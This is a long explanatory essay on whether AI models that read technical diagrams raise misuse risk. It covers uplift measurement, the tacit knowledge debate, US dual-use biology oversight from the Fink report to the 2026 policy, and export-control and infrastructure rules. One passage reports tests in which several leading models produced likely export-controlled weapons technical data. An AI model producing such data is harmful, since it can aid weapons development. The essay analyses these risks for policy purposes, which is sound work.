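# Does better AI reading of technical diagrams and documents raise the risk of misuse?

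## Understanding a document and being able to act on it

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts both images and text. A user can give it a photograph of a laboratory bench, a page of a manual or a drawing of a machine, and ask what it shows. The best models now outscore specialists on some tests of this ability. Most people who use it want to finish an experiment, repair something or read a stack of papers, but a few might want to hurt people. This ability has therefore become part of the debate over misuse risk, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm.

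Whether better reading raises the risk of misuse depends on the difference between comprehension and actionable assistance, which are easy to confuse. Comprehension means correctly saying what a document or image shows, how its parts relate and what it implies. Actionable assistance means help that lets a particular person carry out a step they otherwise couldn't, such as adapted instructions or a diagnosis of what went wrong. A model can be excellent at comprehension and still give someone no actionable assistance if that person already knew the answer, could have looked it up, or cannot use it.

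These materials are ordinary working documents. Biologists use photographs of cultures and instruments, and the figures and tables in research papers. Chemists draw molecules as diagrams in which lines stand for bonds and letters for atoms. Engineers use drawings that give the dimensions of parts, and the operators of factories and waterworks use plant diagrams that show how pipes, valves and instruments connect. Manuals mix all of these with text.

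### How a model takes in a page

A language model works on tokens, which are small chunks of text turned into lists of numbers, so software has to put a picture into the same form before the model can use it. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes the usual design. The software cuts the image into patches of fixed size, a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a further layer converts that list into the format of the text tokens. The model then processes patches and words as one sequence, with position information that roughly preserves where each patch was on the page. This lets the model connect a number printed beside a part with the part itself, and both with the user's question.

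Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches. Newer Claude models accept at most 4,784 patches per image, and the software shrinks anything larger. A letter-size page scanned at 300 dots per inch is well over the limit, so it shrinks to roughly two-thirds of its original width and height. That is adequate for body text but less adequate for tiny part numbers. The guide also warns that the models give only approximate locations and may miscount large numbers of small objects. For PDF files, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns every page into an image and also extracts the page's text, and the model works from both.

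### Five levels, and a bicycle hub

"The model understood the diagram" can mean several things, which the five levels below separate. The levels are a working scheme made for this reference, not a published standard.

| Level | What the model or person does | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Copies the words, numbers and labels | The copy matches the page |
| Interpreting | Explains what the parts are and how they relate | An expert agrees with the explanation |
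| Inferring what is missing | Supplies steps or conditions that the page leaves out | The additions match a fuller source |
| Adapting or troubleshooting | Fits advice to one person's tools, skill and fault | An expert who sees the same evidence gives the same advice |
| Successful execution | Does the work | The thing works |

A beginner who wants to rebuild the front hub of an old bicycle might find the maker's exploded drawing, which shows the parts separated in the order they fit together. Shimano's (1999) drawing for its HB-5500 hub has nine numbered items, the hub's width, some information on which parts interchange with other models, and little else.

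Someone who has never touched a bicycle could transcribe the sheet. They would only need to copy out the parts list, which includes a 108 mm axle, a cone with dust cover and seal ring, and twenty 3/16-inch steel balls, and keep the maker's misspelling of "serrated".

Interpreting the drawing takes some knowledge of mechanics. The balls roll between a cup inside the hub shell and the cone, a conical nut that screws onto the axle. The locknut jams against the cone and stops it from turning. The drawing has balls at both ends of the axle, so twenty balls means ten at each end.

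The drawing doesn't show the grease, the order of work or how tight the cones should be, so a reader has to infer them. It does show a quick release, the lever-operated clamp that holds the wheel in the fork, and a knowledgeable reader can use that to work out how tight to set the cones. The bicycle mechanic Sheldon Brown explains in *Cone Adjustment* that closing a quick release compresses the axle slightly. A hub that feels perfect in the hand will therefore bind on the bicycle, so the cones should be left a little loose when they are adjusted off the bicycle. Working this out takes outside knowledge as well as the drawing, and a large model has a great deal of outside knowledge.

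Suppose the beginner sends a photograph and a complaint: the wheel spun freely on the bench but drags in the fork. The cones are probably too tight, and the fix is to loosen one very slightly, lock it and test again. Brown puts the necessary corrections at a tenth of a turn or less. Park Tool's *Hub Overhaul and Adjustment*, a toolmaker's repair guide, suggests 1/32 of a turn, which is the angle between adjacent spokes on a common 32-hole rim. If no setting removes the looseness without making the wheel stiff, the bearing surfaces have probably worn out and more adjusting won't help. This is troubleshooting, which deals with one person's wheel on a particular day, and people used to go to a shop for it.

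The beginner still has to make the adjustment. Park Tool tells readers to expect several attempts, because tightening the locknut tends to move the cone. A correctly adjusted wheel turns freely and does not knock when someone pulls the rim from side to side.

Transcribing, interpreting and inferring are all comprehension. Actionable assistance usually begins with troubleshooting, though a sufficiently clever inference can also help a stuck person proceed. The levels do not always depend on one another, since an experienced mechanic can rebuild the hub without looking at the drawing. The beginner might well have received the same diagnosis by typing the complaint without attaching a photograph, in which case the model's ability to read images contributed nothing. Any estimate of what reading adds to misuse risk has to account for that possibility, because much of a model's help may come from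 its training rather than from the page.

### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools. Those other tools are the baseline, which in most studies is internet access without AI. A person can't attempt the same task for the first time twice, so researchers usually give one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, then estimate uplift from the difference in their results.

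Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the gap as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

In a hypothetical test where 60 of 100 beginners rebuild the hub with a search engine and 75 of 100 do so with a model, U is 1.25. If only 1 in 100 succeeds with a search engine and 5 in 100 with a model, U is 5, although the model has helped only four more people in a hundred. The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions of the same result, so it helps to know both. When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning flag because people can now do something they couldn't do before.

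They also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the human contributes anything or merely passes on its output. But they object to stopping there. Testers who try to draw harmful content out of a model tend to stop when the content appears, without checking whether a user could use it or could have found it without the model.

A model that correctly explains why quick-release hubs need a little looseness has passed a test of comprehension, but Brown's page and Park Tool's also explain it for free. The same correct answer might help a beginner a great deal if they have only the 1999 parts sheet, very little if they have a search engine and an hour to spare, and not at all if their neighbour fixes bicycles.

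A claim of uplift means little unless it specifies who the user is and what other resources they have. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) build their method for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks around this point in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They want evaluators to decide, before collecting any data, who can participate, what the baseline is, how to score results and what counts as a material effect. They also distinguish between helping someone create a plan and helping them improve an existing one. The latter is close to what happens when users bring their own documents.

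The user's training matters as much as the tools. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence. Novices gain easier access to information but still lack practical skill.

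### Tacit knowledge and capability thresholds

Much of that practical skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned by doing or watching. For the hub, it is the ability to feel a faint knock through the rim and tell it from ordinary roughness. Part of such knowledge can be put into words. Park Tool, for instance, advises choosing the loosest setting that has no knock, rather than judging by smoothness, but a beginner still has to recognise a knock. Developers test models on the part that can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice troubleshooting questions whose answers are "known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves". A high score is informative, but such questions cover only knowledge that someone has already written down. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described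 judgments that rely on sight, touch and even smell, and many doubted that AI could match them. People disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge still is.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards are required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes three cases from 2025 in which developers acted because of uncertainty, without proof of harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as having "high capability" in this area and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning. The concern was what people, especially novices, could do with a model's help,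 which a score for reading diagrams does not measure directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models in biology provide large uplift in information but low and uncertain uplift across the whole chain of practical work, with no steady rise from one model generation to the next. Its estimates are preliminary and rely on developers' own reports.

### Two starting positions

Some scholars of biological weapons hold that materials and skill are the bottleneck, and that reading never was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this case most fully in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In her account, written information is "an incomplete representation of its authors' knowledge". Some of the missing knowledge passes between people only when they work side by side for a long time, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks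 up. Even a flawless protocol needs adapting to local equipment, supplies and expertise. Users without training also cannot tell good AI advice from bad, so a confident wrong answer may set them back. In addition, a document is usually relevant to only one stage of a long process.

Physical constraints also limit what someone can do with a document they understand. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can provide information and troubleshooting but not materials or facilities, and that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint that was actually holding someone back. An older statement of this position, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found that the public models of its day did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond that of internet access, but those models are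 now long out of date.

The opposing position also starts from the need to adapt, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses. If the hard part is fitting general instructions to a particular laboratory, then a model that can see the user's setup helps with exactly that. It can replace an expert at the user's side by reading the user's own photographs and documents, identifying what is wrong and suggesting what to try next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that multimodal models can already give tailored advice in real time through video and audio. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support for laboratory work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge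 as a barrier, since models can describe what makes technical projects succeed. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects models to substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

Both sides agree that models read well. They disagree about how much of an expert's help words and pictures can convey, and about what happens when the advice is wrong. Adjusting the hub is an easy case on both counts. The model cannot feel the knock, but it can describe what to feel for, and the beginner finds out within a minute whether the last adjustment helped. An untrained person has far less to go on when the work takes a week to fail and can fail for a dozen reasons that look alike in a photograph.

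## How oversight of dual-use biology separated findings from usable detail

Long before AI models could read documents, people debated how much of an expert's help can be written down. Some biological research is dual use, meaning the same result can help one person design a vaccine and another cause an outbreak. Since 2004, US advisers and officials have tried several times to separate the findings of such research, which doctors and other scientists may need, from the detail that would let an outsider repeat it. This distinction is close to the one between comprehension and actionable assistance.

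### Experiments of concern

The first attempt was the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired its committee. The committee found that no national or international body had the job of judging, before an experiment began, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. It listed seven classes of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. It wanted informed scientists and doctors to discuss such an experiment before anyone carried it out or, failing that, before anyone published it "in full detail".

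A paper's methods section lets other people repeat the work and catch mistakes, but the same detail can help someone who wants to misuse it. The National Academies committee acknowledged this conflict and did not try to settle it by regulation. Weighing one paper's risks against its benefits takes expert knowledge and depends on the case, so the committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journal editors. It also insisted that its list should not create a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It feared that a vague label would deter people from working in biodefence, and at the time it thought this a greater danger than the accidental publication of something harmful.

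The Fink committee proposed a firmer check on the experiments themselves. Researchers would declare a possible concern on a form that their institution's biosafety committee already used for genetic engineering, and hard cases would go to a national committee. The Fink committee wanted this review early because, by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, colleagues may have heard the results at a conference.

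The report also recommended a standing advisory board, and the government later created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board drew up the guidance in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. Under this guidance, researchers and editors could adjust what they published, when, and to whom. They could "decouple" the worrying material from the useful science, for instance by removing technical details about an enabling technology. The board wanted any restriction to be a rare exception. It conceded in a footnote that most journals would not consider limiting who can read a paper, a point that became important four years later.

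The guidance also lists questions for judging a piece of information: whether it is new, whether someone would have to combine it with other information, whether that other information is available, and how much skill and equipment misuse would take. Researchers ask much the same questions about the baseline and users in an uplift study.

### What "directly misapplied" left out

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) turned advice into a duty for federal agencies, which had to search the research they funded or conducted and apply three tests. The project had to involve at least one of fifteen listed agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus. It had to produce, or be reasonably likely to produce, at least one of seven effects:

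- making an agent more harmful
- undermining immunity or vaccines
- resisting treatment or escaping detection
- surviving or spreading better
- infecting new kinds of host
- making a population more susceptible
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent

Finally, it had to meet the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC), which gets narrower with almost every phrase.

| Words in the 2012 definition | What they leave out |
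|---|---|
| "life sciences research" | Most chemistry and engineering, and documents that are not research, such as an old manual |
| "based on current understanding" | Dangers that only later discoveries reveal |
| "reasonably anticipated" | Far-fetched routes to harm |
| "directly misapplied" | Results that become dangerous only after substantial further work |
| "significant threat with broad potential consequences" | Harm to one person or a handful |

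The government adapted its definition from an earlier criterion by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board had explained that a definition needs to be this narrow because arguably most life sciences research could be misused, so a loose definition would cover nearly all of it. The board also admitted that judging research against any such definition is subjective.

"Directly" is the hardest of these words to apply. If a result is dangerous only when combined with a second piece of information, the board asks in its guidance whether people can already get that second piece. Directness therefore depends partly on what else the reader has. A beginner with only the 1999 parts sheet for the bicycle hub can't use it directly, but a beginner who also has Park Tool's guide nearly can.

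A second policy, issued in September 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for the initial review. The National Institutes of Health's *Tools for the Identification, Assessment, Management, and Responsible Communication of Dual Use* (2014) describes how this works. The lead scientist reports a project to the institution's review committee, which checks the agent and the effects and decides whether the work is dual use research of concern (DURC). The institution tells the funding agency the outcome within 30 days. If the work is DURC, the institution and the agency have 90 days from the committee's decision to draft a plan for limiting the risk, and the agency then has 60 days to finalise it. According to the guide, most DURC was expected to go ahead under such a plan.

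The plan could cover how and where the scientists would communicate their results. If milder measures weren't enough, the 2012 policy allowed an agency to request voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse to fund it. The policy had no step between requesting redaction and classifying the research, which is roughly what the Fink committee had wanted.

Critics raised most of the later complaints while the 2014 policy was still a draft. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) counts eighteen comments on widening the scope. Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven wanted a broader one. Two supported including purely computational experiments. One suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might have one of the seven effects. The government kept the list because this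 kind of review was new to many institutions, but promised to reconsider later. Six comments said the draft contained too little about compliance and enforcement. The office added a separate section on compliance, which tied penalties such as loss of funding to existing rules. The policy still did not cover institutions without federal funding for life sciences, but the government encouraged them to follow it.

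### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish findings without the detail began before either policy existed. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the controversy began when scientists announced that they had made a virus in the laboratory that could pass between mammals.

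The government asked the advisory board to review both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would allow someone to replicate the work. It thought the conclusions mattered to public health everywhere, since governments that knew the virus could adapt to mammals would have more reason to watch for it. It also thought that far fewer people needed the details, and that misuse of them might start a pandemic. The advice had no legal force, but the journals were willing to consider it if scientists with a legitimate need could still see the full papers. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this line of work, and the pause lasted a year.

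Nobody had a system for showing the full papers only to selected readers. Such a system would have required someone to decide who qualified, check them, and stop them from passing the text on. Some of the laboratories with the strongest claim to see the papers were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, and those countries had been supplying virus samples and expected to share in the results. Export law was another obstacle. US controls generally exempt openly published research, but a paper with restricted circulation may lose that exemption, as the U.S. Government warned in a footnote to the 2012 policy. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, a group of mostly flu specialists and officials preferred full publication after a delay, partly because no workable system of restricted access could be ready in time.

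The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, just as the government issued the first DURC policy. With revised manuscripts and further information from the researchers, it voted 18 to 0 to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority no longer believed the papers would immediately enable misuse, and thought the genetic details could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the health secretary agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

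Six members still opposed publishing the Rotterdam paper in that form. One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in April that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. He also objected that the board had postponed the underlying problem, since it would have no better way to handle the next such manuscript.

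Both sides could tell fairly easily which parts of the papers were findings and which were methods, and an editor could have separated them quickly. The plan failed because the people who needed the detail were scattered across the world, and nobody had a way to share it with them without releasing it to everyone. The case is therefore weak evidence that findings and detail can't be separated in a paper, but much stronger evidence that a system for restricted access has to exist before anyone needs it.

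### From a list to a judgement of risk

In May 2024 the government replaced its earlier policies with a single one covering both DURC and pathogens altered in ways that might cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the new policy potentially expanded the number of projects counted as DURC. It covered many more agents and dropped the word "directly" from the definition of DURC. According to Texas Tech University's *Appendix A*, adapted from the federal guide to the policy, research now qualified if someone could misapply its results "with no, or only minor, modification". This is a plainer test of how close to usable a result has to be, but it doesn't specify who would do the modifying, and a change that is minor for a working virologist may be impossible for a novice.

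In an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. People who had to apply the policy were less pleased. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who supported the policy's aims but found its language ambiguous and its requirements unfunded. One participant said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret and apply the same rule differently. Some also feared that risky research would move to places with less oversight, because the policy covered only federally funded work.

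On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be revised or replaced and for federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research to be halted. Gain-of-function usually means altering an organism so that it acquires or strengthens some property. Many such experiments are routine, and the order was aimed at those that make pathogens more dangerous. In June the National Institutes of Health's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would carry out the order. The University of Maine explained to its staff that NIH would end support for such work in certain foreign settings and suspend the rest until a new policy existed. By September the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research were losing patience.

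The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office approved on 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July. It replaces the DURC category with two others. "International research of concern" is defined mainly by where the work happens and who does it. It covers life sciences research with foreign countries, institutions or people that the government considers a concern, and some research in countries with inadequate oversight. The "dangerous gain-of-function" category succeeds the old scientific tests, and federal agencies may not fund any research in it.

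The new definition keeps the seven effects of 2012 almost unchanged but drops the list of agents and any version of "directly misapplied". Research is now dangerous gain-of-function if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the effects and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only potentially meets this definition goes to a single independent federal review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Experts in the field would have to expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", not just consider it technically possible. The policy does not quantify that likelihood.

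The government has in effect adopted the lone suggestion from the 2014 comments. A list is easy to check, and two institutions will usually read it the same way, but it misses anything that isn't on it. A judgement of risk can catch an unlisted organism, but it depends heavily on who is judging. For example, under the 2012 policy, the inquiry into a study of bread mould ended at the first question because mould wasn't among the fifteen agents. The 2026 definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms that spoil food, so a scientist who wants federal money to study mould must consider whether the work could have one of the seven effects with serious consequences. The scientist must also attest to the answer in writing, even though it will almost certainly be no.

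The new policy also makes the line between findings and detail less important. Under the DURC rules, scientists usually did the work and then considered how to communicate it, but a study that never takes place produces no findings to publish or methods to redact. The policy still addresses information to a limited extent. Significant consequences "could include an information hazard", a term the policy does not define. Plans for limiting risk may include telling publishers about a study before submission, and journals "could consider" stricter review for some manuscripts.

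The policy covers AI only briefly. Its prohibition excludes purely computational research, which may include developing models and software or even designing new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically make or modify such an agent. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the policy as alluding to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology. The policy has no provision about chatbots that explain published papers.

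### Complaints and replies

Scientists object mostly to the 2026 policy's breadth. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs, the American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down such broadly defined research would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says the wording leaves room for anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text gives these critics some grounds, since one passage allows agencies 180 days to issue guidance on implementation and a later one allows 120.

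The government replies that the old rules were worse. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness agency, describes them as "multiple, complex and subjective" and presents the new policy as one clear standard. It adds that the policy is not intended to stop researchers from doing or publishing basic and applied work, does not ban medical countermeasures, and allows faster review of urgent projects. These assurances answer the charge of a total ban, but they don't do much to help a biosafety officer decide what "substantial risk" means. "Subjective" is also an odd criticism of the old rules, since the new policy replaces a list with a judgement.

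Enforcement is firmer than before. The U.S. Government can revoke funding and bar violators from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must also report relevant work that other funders support. The largest gap is that a laboratory with no federal money is still free to ignore the policy. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

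### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of the biologists' method for reviewing publications carries over to AI models, although a review board can't simply treat a model as a very large publication. The advisory board's questions about novelty, missing pieces and skill are also worth asking about a model's answer. Developers can apply decoupling by training a model to explain why a paper matters while withholding how to repeat the work. Refusal tests are needed to check whether models do this reliably.

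The review process itself is poorly suited to AI models. All of these policies apply to one identified project or paper at a time, though reviewers may return to it. The 2012 policy covered progress reports as well as proposals, and the 2026 policy requires scientists to keep assessing their work and institutions to re-examine, at least once a year, any funded project that the federal body has reviewed. The reviewers know the scientists' names and have weeks or months to decide. Under the 2014 rules, the plan for a single project could take 150 days after the committee's decision. A model, by contrast, answers a great many strangers within seconds, mostly about documents that are already public. The Fink committee wanted expert judgement on each case, but no group of experts can provide that for every conversation, so developers have to make most of their judgements in advance, when they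 test and train the model.

Reviewers using the old questions also tend to let public documents through. By the board's test of novelty, a 1985 paper that anyone can find in a library adds little risk. That test was sensible when the danger lay in announcing something new. But a reader who could never make sense of the paper may understand it with help from a model that explains the figures, supplies the missing background and adapts the procedure to the equipment at hand. A review of only the paper's contents would miss this increase in what the reader can do, because the paper is no more novel than before.

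Redaction has a similar weakness. Removing a method protects it only from readers who cannot work it out. A mechanic, for example, can work out the steps missing from the bicycle hub's drawing. Redaction therefore protects less as models get better at inferring what is missing. How much less is an empirical question that the bicycle drawing can't settle, because published instructions cover bicycle hubs thoroughly, whereas a new experimental result may depend on facts that appear nowhere else.

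A developer has some advantages over a journal editor. Nobody can recall a paper once thousands of people have downloaded it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model's behaviour after release, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. It can also give verified professionals fuller answers than it gives the public, a kind of selective access that nobody could arrange in 2012. It would still have to decide who counts as a professional, in which countries, and on what evidence. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is much closer to publishing a paper, because anyone can then run a copy and the developer loses most of these advantages.

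The subject matter also differs, because the DURC rules and their successor cover proposed biological research. They don't cover pump manuals or waterworks plans, for which other laws exist. Even within biology, the 2026 policy applies when someone plans to make or alter an organism, whatever software or reading led to the plan.

Some leaders of AI companies have also asked for controls on physical materials. Nextgov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 urging lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories warned that AI may weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. A supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the customer understood a paper or who explained it to them.

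## How the law treats weapons drawings and infrastructure plans

The DURC rules applied to research projects. US law has different rules for drawings of weapon parts and plans of substations, which are usually working documents. Arms-export rules restrict who may receive weapons drawings, and the federal energy regulator restricts who may see the detailed plans that power and pipeline companies file with it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article whose author said he had used only unclassified sources. This law wasn't designed with chatbots in mind, but it contains some of the most careful official thinking about when a diagram becomes dangerous.

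### Weapons drawings

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control weapons and military equipment ("defense articles") and information about them. *Technical data*, an entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines technical data as information required to design, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article. This includes blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions and documentation. The University of Washington's *Technical Data*, a summary of the export rules, also lists diagrams, tables and manuals, so the rules cover such information in almost any format.

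Technical data does not include general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic marketing information on what a product is for, or general descriptions of a system. It also does not include anything in the public domain, an exclusion that the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* repeats. An explanation of why bearings need some clearance falls under the exclusion for commonly taught principles, even when the bearing is in a military vehicle. The exact clearance for that vehicle's bearing is probably technical data, unless someone has published it.

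A model can produce such information without seeing a drawing. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The testers worked with a specialist who used to assess whether items fell under these rules for the State Department. Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data. The article argues that export law depends on content, so a missile schematic poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked file. However, the tests concern a legal category, and text can count as technical data without enabling anyone to build anything.

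The arms rules also control help separately from documents. ITAR Consultant's unofficial *Definitive ITAR Guide* describes a "defense service" as including assistance or training for foreign persons in designing, making, repairing or using defense articles. A company needs the State Department's approval before it provides one. Under that description, an engineer who tells a foreign customer to make a weapon part a little looser may be providing a defense service without revealing any secret. This kind of help is close to actionable assistance.

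The Commerce Department runs a separate system of export controls for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a broad and a narrow reading of the extension. On the broad reading, a company might need a licence before foreign customers could use its model remotely. On the narrow reading, the department is concerned with what the models' outputs could do in offensive operations. Neither reading depends on which document a customer uploads.

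### Plans of the energy system

The restrictions on energy documents date from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), an order that the Commission attributed to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the continuing threat of terrorism. The current rule in the eCFR covers "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed critical infrastructure. The information must also meet four conditions:

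- it relates details about producing, transporting or distributing energy
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack on critical infrastructure
- it is exempt from compulsory disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records
- it does not simply give the infrastructure's general location

A dot on a map that marks a substation fails the last condition. The substation's detailed design may well meet all four.

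The "could be useful" test is much looser than the DURC definition's "directly misapplied", and it ignores whether an attacker has the skill to use the plan. The Commission can use such a loose test because it has a system for sharing documents with selected people without publishing them, which nobody had ready for the bird flu papers in 2012. Landowners near a project can get detailed route drawings by proving that they own the land. Most other outsiders must explain what they need the information for, why they can't manage without it and whether other available information would do. A coordinator then weighs their need against the sensitivity of the material. Successful applicants sign an agreement to use the material only for the stated purpose, keep it secure and discuss it only with authorised recipients.

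The rule still has gaps. ISO New England and other grid operators and utilities note in their *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) that the Commission has not updated it since 2016. The designation applies only to information that a federal agency has generated or received, so an identical file that passes between a grid operator and a consultant may have much weaker protection. Files that model the flow of power also tend to describe equipment in neighbouring regions, so an operator's sensitive information may be available from a less careful neighbour.

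The petitioners warn that the risks from disclosures that look low-risk individually may compound as advanced analysis draws on more of them, and they mention AI as a growing threat. Their examples are mostly ordinary break-ins, such as the 2022 hack of the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy, which exposed transmission data and model files. These examples support the case for better security but offer little evidence that anyone has yet assembled a sensitive plan from harmless pieces. The petitioners also want to avoid restricting access too much. New York's grid operator alone handles between 1,421 and 2,461 requests for such information a year, mainly to connect new projects, and university researchers need it too.

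### The hydrogen bomb article

The government made its boldest claim about public information in a lawsuit against a magazine, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). According to the findings of fact by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy an article in February 1979 by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

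The defendants argued that the article contained only what any "diligent seeker" could find, and that conjecture about harm could not justify censorship before publication. The government replied that some of the material was new, and that even public information could be restricted if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The government also had an unusually strong statute in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone conceives it.

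Judge Robert Warren barred publication on 26 March. He found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, but he also gave real weight to Morland's collation, which had taken enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few people who bought the magazine could have done that. A model that reads images well could make this kind of skill much less rare.

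Warren also wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because the work takes a large industrial base and a team of able scientists. He thought a medium-sized country that had these might move faster with the article, since it could avoid blind alleys. He recalled a French team in the 1930s that made an oversight, elementary in hindsight, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. In the terms of an uplift study, the user was a country with scientists and factories, and the baseline was the same country without the article.

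He decided the case by comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation. This argument is hard to limit, because a sufficiently terrible outcome can outweigh free speech even when publication is very unlikely to cause it.

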